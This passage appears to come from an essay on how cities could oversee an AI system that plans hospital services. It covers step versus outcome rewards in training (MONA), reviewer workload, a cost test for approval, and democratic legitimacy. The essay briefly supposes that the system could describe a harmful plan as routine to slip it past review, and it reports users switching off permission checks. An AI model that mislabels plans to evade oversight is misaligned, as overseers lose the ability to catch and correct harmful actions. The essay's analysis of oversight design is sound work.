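Rewarding steps gave the most correct answers, but the model trained only on steps wrote long solutions that often contradicted themselves. Palandye and colleagues say in their summary that step rewards produced more valid reasoning, but their figures for steps-only training don't support this. Rewarding mostly steps, with a little weight on the answer, looks best overall.

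The step scores came from comparing each calculation with a worked solution, so training on steps had information that training on answers lacked. Nobody has a worked solution for running a hospital. For now, rewarding results looks better for capable models on problems with checkable answers, while rewarding steps can help a weak model when somebody already knows the right steps. Developers may well combine the two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that people believe OpenAI does, but they are inferring this from its published research because OpenAI hasn't disclosed its full method.

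None of this measures how much capability or time MONA sacrifices, since most process supervision today still trains on the total reward across steps. The score for a step is also often an estimate of how likely the solution is to end in a correct answer. If a developer makes that estimate by completing the solution many times from that step, outcomes still influence the training.

As in Karnofsky's loop, a system trained with MONA can still read last month's figures before it proposes its next step, and the overseer can read them before she scores that step. Lindner told Filan that MONA sometimes learned from less data because it found good first steps more easily and then explored from there. It also needs somewhat less computation. But collecting the approval is expensive, and Lindner didn't dispute Filan's guess that this expense probably outweighs the savings.

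### Reviewers' hours

The labour needed to approve plans is easier to estimate. Suppose the city uses the system in all its departments and the system submits 400 plans a week. At three hours each, reviewing them takes 1,200 hours, which is full-time work for 30 people.

If the panel spends three hours each on only the riskiest 5% of plans, those 20 plans take 60 hours. Ten minutes for each of the other 380 adds about 63 hours, for a total of 123 hours, or enough work for about three reviewers. A city should probably hire a fourth, because a panel with no slack builds up a backlog in any busy week.

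The value of this saving depends on how well the riskiest plans are identified. Suppose 10 of the 400 plans are harmful, and that full review catches 80% of harmful plans while a ten-minute look catches 15%. Thirty reviewers giving every plan a full review would miss 2 harmful plans a week. If the sorting puts 7 of the 10 in the group for full review, the smaller panel misses about 4. If the sorting is no better than chance, it misses about 8. The system shouldn't do the sorting itself, since describing a plan as routine would be the easiest way to get it through.

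Besides the money spent on salaries, a review can delay benefits to the public. If a discharge lounge would save 20 minutes for each of 200 emergency patients a day, a three-week review adds 1,400 hours to their total waiting time. This is a good reason to approve the lounge quickly on its own, rather than delay it while the panel argues about a ward closure in the same plan.

Data from programming give a rough estimate of how much human approval reduces output. Anthropic reports that among its Teams and Enterprise customers who have adopted auto mode, in which a model does most of the checking, users ship about 25% more pull requests (packages of changes proposed for a program). If the automation caused the whole difference, approving actions by hand reduced output by a fifth. But the figure isn't from a randomised trial. Keen and productive programmers may have switched first, and more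 pull requests don't necessarily mean better software. The figure also concerns approval of single actions, which interrupts people far more often than approval of plans.

People who find approval tiresome get around it. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off its permission checks or told it to stop asking about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted auto mode because tired engineers were drifting toward skipping the checks entirely. A review that takes too long can therefore protect less than a quicker one would.

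### How long public reviews take

Governments already review plans before anyone carries them out, and some of those reviews take years. The National Environmental Policy Act requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before they go ahead. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) reports that environmental impact statements, the most thorough of these studies, took a median of 2.2 years for those finished in 2024, 28% less than in 2020. That time runs from the agency's formal notice that it intends to prepare a statement, so an agency can look faster by doing more of the work beforehand.

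The government completes few of these statements. The Council on Environmental Quality's *EIS Timelines Report* (2025) covers 1,903 of them over 15 years, or about 127 a year nationwide. The White House's *New Data Shows Biden-Harris Administration Improved Speed of Federal Permitting* (2025) puts them at roughly 1% of environmental analyses under the law. Agencies therefore already do something like reserving full review for the riskiest 5% of plans, though they fully review an even smaller share.

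Part of that time may be useful. The R Street Institute (2021), a think tank, found that agencies that spent longer preparing their documents tended to do better in court. The Forest Service, which works quickly, was 1.4 times as likely to be sued as other agencies. This is weak evidence, because agencies handle different projects and face different opponents.

People also blame review for delays it didn't cause. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group sceptical of calls to cut environmental review, argues that such review is seldom the main reason a project is late. A council should expect its own panel to be blamed in the same way. For example, if a discharge lounge spends three weeks in review and five months waiting for nurses, the supplier will probably mention only the review when explaining the delay.

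### When approval is worth its cost

Whether to review a plan depends on what would happen if a bad one went ahead. Suppose a share $p$ of plans are harmful and reviewers catch a fraction $q$ of those. A harmful plan does damage $h$ per day for the $d$ days until somebody notices, and then costs $R$ to repair. If reviewing a plan costs $c$, including the delay, review is worth it when

$$p\,q\,(h\,d + R) > c$$

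Suppose $p$ = 2%, $q$ = 50%, and reviewers cost $100 an hour. A bad change to the nursing roster might do $500 of damage a day for two days, with nothing to repair afterwards. Reviewing such a change is worth $10 on average, which is less than the cost of a ten-minute look, so an automated check is enough. A mistaken ward closure might cost $5,000 a day for 180 days and another $2 million to reverse. Reviewing it is worth $29,000 on average, which would justify three hours of reading and a four-week delay, even if each day of delay cost $1,000.

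Approval is most valuable where $d$ or $R$ is large. A flawed measure makes $d$ large because recorded waiting times look fine while patients get worse at home. Slow feedback also makes $d$ large, as when nobody learns for years how a ward closure affected families. Irreversible acts make $R$ large, and a death cannot be repaired at all. The city loses little by approving only the goal when the measure is good, results come quickly, and mistakes are easy to undo.

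Similar reasoning applies to training. Farquhar and colleagues consider MONA most valuable when people can't evaluate outcomes well and don't trust themselves to judge the steps along the way. A developer training a system to write nursing rosters, which a computer can check, has little reason to use it.

### Competing with cities that skip review

Even if approving the means is worth the delay and lost capability, a city may find it hard to keep doing it. Byrnes imagines one chief executive who insists on process-based supervision and a rival who lets the team do whatever works, and asks how much more powerful the rival's AI system would be. Cities face a milder version of that choice. Suppose a neighbouring city approves only the goal and reports a three-hour wait by June, while the wait in the city with a panel is still three and a half hours. Newspapers will compare the two figures, and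 nurses and funding may move to the hospital that seems to be doing better.

The comparison is predictably unfair to review. The salaries and late openings are visible at once, while the benefit is mostly harm that never happened, such as the illnesses frail patients would have suffered at home if the panel had approved all three changes to their care. The neighbour may also have gained some of the minutes in its figure by changing when the clock starts or stops.

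American environmental review has faced this kind of pressure. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) gave agencies two years to finish an impact statement, though they could extend the deadline in writing. In January 2026 the Council on Environmental Quality repealed its own regulations on these reviews (National Law Review, *CEQ Formally Repeals NEPA Regulations Leading to a New Look for NEPA*, 2026). The Environmental Protection Agency has proposed hard deadlines for its own reviews. E&E News' *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules* traces much of that proposal to laws that Congress passed in 2023 and 2025, after Republicans and some Democrats complained that reviews made projects slower and more expensive.

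A city can relieve some of the pressure by reviewing less where review achieves little, and by publishing what the panel refused and why. It can't make neighbouring cities do the same, but a state government could, by funding only hospitals that submit irreversible steps for approval and let an outside auditor measure waiting times from when patients arrive. A neighbouring city could then no longer gain by closing a ward without review or by changing when the wait starts to count, and the two cities would compete on how long patients actually wait.

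## Whose approval counts as the public's

A state that makes hospitals submit irreversible steps for approval must also decide who may approve them. A ward nurse may be the best judge of whether a discharge lounge will work, but her approval does not commit the city to opening one, whereas a council's vote does, even if most councillors understand the plan less well than her. So a reviewer's good judgment is not enough to make their approval count as the public's.

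In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) asks what people use power for, how they use it, and whether they have the right to use it. Shortening waits is a good use of the hospital system's power, but it doesn't show whether the system followed rules that anyone could check, or whether someone with the right to do so put it in charge.

### Good results that nobody can follow

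In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher argues that public decisions can lose legitimacy even as their results improve. He uses *algocracy* to mean a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He concedes that such a system may do a lot of good. It could find tax evaders whom an understaffed revenue agency would miss, and careful designers might make it less biased than officials. But he thinks a legitimate procedure must let people take part in it and understand it, and that increasing reliance on algorithms makes both harder.

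Danaher thinks both results and procedure matter. If only results mattered, a court could mistreat witnesses whenever this made its verdicts more accurate. But a respectful process isn't enough if it leads to terrible decisions. He therefore treats the loss of understanding as a real harm that a government has to weigh against better results.

How much people need to understand is harder to settle. Danaher says that knowing a system's general purpose isn't enough. If people know only that a program picks out likely tax evaders, they can't criticise the factors it uses. Likewise, a family that knows the hospital system sends home patients who are likely to do well should also be able to find out whether it counts living alone as a risk, and to argue that it should.

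He is also pessimistic about human review. If the reviewer can't follow the system's reasoning, she has little to review. If she can follow it because she is an expert, everyone else has to trust her judgment, and power moves from the algorithm to a small group of specialists. Giving each citizen an AI adviser would make them depend on whoever built it.

Danaher acknowledges that people already rely on experts for most public decisions, but he calls this a compromise that people should improve on if they can. That seems a little harsh when experts can explain themselves to informed outsiders and rivals can challenge them, an arrangement Thomas Christiano accepts as democratic. But it is a fair criticism of a panel whose members only vouch for the system.

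### Approving a plan that somebody else wrote

Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines an AI system called Landru that studies the whole population's wishes and writes better laws than politicians do. Eventually the citizens vote to let it make all policy. Slater stipulates that the laws are good and are the ones well-informed citizens would have chosen, but thinks something is still missing because the citizens haven't authorized them.

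Slater compares this to an assistant who orders new furniture without asking. Her employer can reasonably feel wronged, even if he would have ordered the same furniture a week later. If he had told her to make such decisions herself, she would not have wronged him, but the decisions still wouldn't be his. Slater thinks this matters for communities because they, like individuals, value autonomy. A community is autonomous only if its own choices shape its life and it can answer for the consequences.

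Slater allows that an AI system or a small group could draft a community's policy, explain it to the public and put it to a vote. The public would need to know why the policy is better than the alternatives, but it's enough if some people can follow the explanation and explain it to the rest. A city can therefore ratify a plan that an AI system wrote, as plan approval requires.

Slater also thinks the public must have a say regularly, so one vote to hand everything to Landru would not be enough. He doesn't specify how often people must vote or in how much detail, and he writes that in some cases it may be enough for the public to indicate a general direction. So his argument doesn't rule out approving only the goal, though Richardson would point out that people often discover what they want from a goal by comparing plans.

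### Plans nobody can explain

On Slater's account, a community can't authorize a policy from a black box, because nobody can tell the community the reasons for the policy. This seems to rule out authorizing the evening drug schedule, which no doctor can explain.

Lazar considers a similar case, in which patients choose between a treatment that doctors can explain and a mysterious one that works better. Most would take the mysterious one. He thinks medicine is unusual because researchers can test a treatment in randomised trials, and patients have good reason to trust their doctors, who also want them to recover. Governments often use algorithms where none of this holds. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because a program predicts another arrest, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released.

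The council could therefore authorize a trial of the evening schedule, since anyone can explain a trial's purpose, its risks and when it will stop. If the trial goes well, the council can approve the schedule because it worked, which outsiders can check. The city can't test an unexplained plan to close the rehabilitation ward by comparing randomly chosen closures with wards that stay open, because it has only one such ward. The hospital's interest in saving money also conflicts with the families' interest in not becoming full-time carers. The council should refuse the closure and ask for a plan that the system can explain, even if that plan's forecast is worse. If the council votes for the closure anyway, it is approving only the promised result.

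### What the city has to explain

Lazar holds that power over a community must meet a *publicity* requirement, meaning that a reasonably competent member must be able to work out whether those who govern do so legitimately and with proper authority. Suppose a town lets a computer choose 100 residents at random to issue fines for littering, and keeps no record of the choice. The next day, one of those residents orders a stranger to pick up litter. She can't show that anyone appointed her, so Lazar doubts that she has any authority over the stranger.

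He compares authorization with consent. Agreeing to something without knowing what it is hardly counts as consent, and people can withdraw consent only if they know they gave it. Because the whole community authorizes the use of power, he thinks those who govern owe explanations mainly to the community, not only to the person a decision affects. The city would owe every resident an explanation of its discharge policy, including those who have never been to hospital.

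According to Lazar, members of the public need to know what rules the system applied and on what evidence, whether it treated similar cases alike, and whether a slight change in the data would have reversed the decision. They also need a record of who made each decision and the chain of authority from the public to that person. They don't need an account of how the neural network works. His example is Robodebt, an automated system the Australian government used to send thousands of debt notices to people who had received benefits. A lawsuit revealed that the system averaged their incomes, and knowing this was enough to see that it applied a rule it shouldn't have.

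For the arrivals software, one sentence would be enough to let a resident with no technical training object: "The clock will start at the first assessment instead of at the door."

Some philosophers reject the publicity requirement. They argue that a government might be legitimate even if ordinary people can't tell, just as a will can be valid even if the heirs can't check the signatures. Even if these philosophers are right, a city has a practical reason to explain itself, because it can't correct an abuse that nobody can detect.

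### Four possible approvers

At 400 plans a week, the city's AI system would submit about 20,800 a year. The numbers of plans in this table are rough guesses.

| Approver | What they judge well | Plans they could study in a year | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Aims, trade-offs, and services they have used | 1 or 2 | Nobody, though they live with the result |
| Elected council | Conflicts between groups, and whether a plan is worth its cost | About 100 | Voters, at the next election |
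| Randomly chosen citizens' panel | Hard trade-offs, after several days of study | About 12 | Nobody, unless the city makes it publish its reasons |
| Expert officials | Whether the steps will work, and the medical risks | Thousands | The council, which can dismiss them |

The people with the strongest claim to speak for the public can study the fewest plans. Officials can review all the plans, but they are unelected, and medical training doesn't qualify them to decide how much unpaid care families should provide.

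Citizens' panels are the least familiar option. Slater describes a proposal by the philosopher Alexander Guerrero for single-subject legislatures, each made up of about 300 randomly chosen people. Members would serve three years, with 100 replaced every year, and could call on experts. Guerrero hopes this would make lawmakers harder to buy, because each member would have a small influence over one subject for a short time, while a powerful politician may be worth cultivating for decades.

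Lachlan Umbers, another philosopher, replies that the rich could fund the experts instead, and that inexperienced members may be easier to mislead. Cristina Lafont objects that a panel is still a minority ruling everyone else, however closely it resembles the population. Slater's own complaint is that the public hasn't authorized the panel's decisions. Ireland avoided this problem when a citizens' assembly set the question for its referendum on abortion and voters decided it.

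In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue that language models can help people find information and hold leaders to account, but should stay well away from formal democratic decisions. They describe projects that train models to predict a person's political preferences, including one that used survey data from Brazil's 2022 election. In principle, a city could handle the volume of plans by having such models stand in for its voters and "vote" on all 400 by Friday. One reason not to is that, as in the case of Slater's assistant, correctly predicting that the employer would have ordered the furniture isn't the same as asking him.

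### A tiered scheme for the hospital

No single approver can do the whole job, so the city could divide it according to what each plan would change.

Voters would approve the aims and the scheme, perhaps at each local election. They would decide, for example, whether the city should shorten waits for the seriously ill first, and which kinds of steps need more than an official's approval.

The medical director would approve routine plans, such as preparing medicines the evening before patients go home. She could also approve the discharge lounge, after asking the wards that would lose nurses. Automated checks would handle small changes to the roster.

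The council would decide on anything irreversible or expensive, and on any change to how the hospital measures waiting. It set the goal as three hours from arrival at the door, and nobody below the council should be able to change what that means. If only cost and reversibility counted, an official would decide on the arrivals software, because it costs little and is easy to remove.

A citizens' panel would review plans that move a burden from one group to another. The plan to close the rehabilitation ward would go to the panel before the council votes, because it relies on care at home and could leave relatives with much of the work.

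The city also has to decide how much the panel's conclusion counts. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) sets out levels of democratic control, from giving advice to deciding when and how the public gets to decide. At the level just above advice, a panel's decision takes effect unless the authority vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance. That would suit the hospital, since the council would remain responsible but couldn't quietly ignore the panel. Ovadya and colleagues warn against binding an authority to a badly run process, so the city should first check that the panel is representative and well informed.

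Somebody will still sort a plan into the wrong tier, so the scheme should let any reviewer, or a few hundred residents with a petition, send a plan up to the next tier.

### Deciding which plans come up

Whoever chooses the plans can influence the result without casting a vote. Suppose nine councillors have to choose between closing the ward, opening the lounge and hiring home carers. Their preferences are:

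- Three prefer the closure to the lounge, and the lounge to the carers.
- Three prefer the lounge to the carers, and the carers to the closure.
- Three prefer the carers to the closure, and the closure to the lounge.

In votes between two options at a time, the closure beats the lounge, the lounge beats the carers, and the carers beat the closure, each by six to three. A chair who wants the closure can hold the vote between the lounge and the carers first. The lounge wins, then loses to the closure. The council closes the ward, although six of its nine members would rather hire carers. A chair who wanted the carers or the lounge could get that result by changing the order.

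Submitting only one plan is even easier. A council that has promised shorter waits will probably accept a mediocre plan if the alternative is four-hour waits for another year. An AI system that writes all the plans has this power and may use it unintentionally. For example, it may never draft the home-care plan because similar plans have seldom won approval.

The usual safeguard is to demand alternatives. The council could require at least two substantially different plans, one of them from a rival system, and choose among them in a single ranked vote. It should also be able to ask for a plan that nobody has proposed. With a ranked vote, the chair no longer controls the order of votes, though the underlying disagreement remains.

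Reviewers also need some control over when they meet. At the lowest level of public involvement that Ovadya and colleagues describe, the authority decides when to consult people, what to ask them, and how to interpret the answer. At a higher level, it commits in advance to starting a binding process whenever a stated condition is met. The city could rule that any proposal to remove more than ten hospital beds automatically goes to the citizens' panel. The supplier would then have a reason to propose removing nine beds at a time, so the limit should apply to the total over a year.

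### Overseers are not representatives

The people who score an AI system's steps during training may influence the city's plans more than the council does. If they consistently give early hospital discharge high scores, they partly decide how much care families should provide. They may be excellent doctors, but nobody in the city chose them, can dismiss them, or knows who they are. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that automating a decision often brings in outside experts who make policy choices without the authority of the institution that made the policy.

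Choosing more representative overseers wouldn't be enough. Anthropic once asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and assess principles for an AI system. It removed duplicates, slightly reworded some principles and trained a research model on the result. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic later used one of the clauses in training a model it released. They say the exercise arguably informed the company's decision, because the company kept the power to decide. Even if Anthropic had promised to adopt every principle, a sample of Americans couldn't have authorized a particular city to close its ward.

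A council can get some control over this influence. It could ask the developer for the guidelines the overseers used, and refuse to buy the system unless the developer changed those the council disliked. The council's vote would give the guidelines some local authority, but it would not cover the thousands of scores that overseers gave under them, let alone a plan the system wrote later.

### Voting after trying it

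People usually approve a plan on paper, before they know what it is like to live with. In an early Google DeepMind experiment, people instead played an investment game under two rules for sharing money, then voted on which rule to play under again (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*).

Each group had four players. In each of ten rounds, they received coins and decided how many to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them. One player always received ten coins, while the other three received between two and ten each. Suppose all four receive ten coins and the rule divides the fund equally. If everyone contributes everything, each gets 16 coins back. A player who keeps her ten while the others contribute all of theirs ends up with 22, so she gains by free riding. Under this rule, contributions fell as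 the game went on.

The researchers trained simulated players to imitate people's play and voting. They then used reinforcement learning to find the sharing rule that won the most simulated votes. The resulting rule paid players according to the share of their own coins they had contributed, which helped those who started with less. It returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins. New groups of people then tried it against other rules.

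| Rival rule | People who voted for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Divide the fund equally | 66% |
| Pay each player in proportion to the coins they contributed | 61% |
| Pay according to the share of their own coins they contributed | 54.5% |
| A rule the AI designed for simulated players who only maximized their own winnings | 57% |
| Payments chosen by trained human referees | 63% |

The referees were 61 former players who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. They competed only in games where one player had ten coins and the others had four. When the other three players received only two coins each, the AI's rule won 47.4% of votes against the rule based on shares of players' own coins, which was not reliably different from an even split.

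Unlike a council reading a plan, these voters knew what the rule was like in practice. But they had to learn how each rule worked by playing, and no one explained why it was a good one. Slater would want them to have the reasons too. Koster and colleagues could have explained the reasons, because the AI's rule was simple enough to draw as a chart.

The hospital could copy part of this. It could run the discharge lounge for three months, close it for three, and ask staff and patients which they preferred. Staff could compare the two periods, but most patients would see only one, and those who became ill at home might never answer. The hospital also could not try out a ward closure for ten rounds.

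The game also gave the rich player a protection that frail patients don't have. The rule designed for purely self-interested players paid mainly the three poorer players, who were the majority. The rich player soon stopped contributing, everyone lost money, and the rule was unpopular. A hospital plan that helps most patients but harms a frail minority could remain popular, because frail patients have no money to withhold. A vote after experience would therefore need a separate limit on harm to small groups.

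### Public trust and the human signature

People seem to care whether a human takes part. *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, a 2020 paper by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, compared decisions by EU politicians, by AI alone, and by politicians and AI together in an online experiment with 572 people. Participants thought politicians alone gave citizens the most say. On the process and its results, they rated politicians with AI about as highly as politicians alone, but tended to consider AI alone illegitimate.

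Other studies suggest that the kind of involvement matters. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, discuss a 2019 experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods within a group. People didn't think the algorithm was fairer after learning how it worked, but they did after their group could discuss the result, try alternatives and change it, even though 80% of groups changed nothing. They may have valued having a say, or they may have become convinced that no better division existed. Either explanation is a reason to let reviewers compare and amend plans.

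Wielinga and Buijsman also report a 2022 study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman. When an algorithm's decision was based on arbitrary or morally dubious reasons, participants considered it illegitimate whether the result was good or bad. When the reasons were acceptable, they considered decisions with good results more legitimate than those with bad results. That fits Danaher's view that both results and procedure count, though participants may have disliked bad reasons only because they expected them to produce bad decisions later.

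These studies measure what people believe, and people can be wrong. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that the public regarded Volkswagen and Enron as respectable companies until their misconduct came out. They also warn that people become reluctant to question systems they use every day. A survey can show the council whether residents would accept its scheme, but not whether the scheme gives anyone the right to close a ward.

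If a human signature makes an AI decision look legitimate, a supplier has a reason to add one even if the signer catches no errors. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, made this objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight expected of them, so requiring it gives a false sense of security, makes faulty systems easier to adopt, and helps suppliers and agencies avoid blame. After a bad discharge, for example, the hospital could point out that a doctor had approved it, even if she had approved 60 others that morning.

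The objection is strong against reviewers who have no time, no independent evidence and no real power to refuse. It is weaker against a panel that rejects plans and publishes its reasons, but reviewers miss bad plans so often that a city shouldn't assume its own panel is like that. The city could test the panel by slipping flawed plans in among the real ones and publishing how many it caught. It could also write contracts that make the supplier liable for a faulty plan regardless of who signed it. Removing the reviewer wouldn't solve the problem of blame, since the supplier could then blame the software.

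Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting it. This is a form of ratification in which the agency asks the public to approve both the plans and the arrangement for reviewing them.

European law relies heavily on the kind of oversight Green criticises. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations, though awareness alone may not do much to prevent it.

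These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a law that took effect in July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The listed uses include deciding which emergency patients to treat first, but it is less clear whether a system that plans lounges and ward closures would count as high-risk. Even if it did, the hospital could comply by giving a trained employee the power to override it, without asking the council or any patient to approve the plan.
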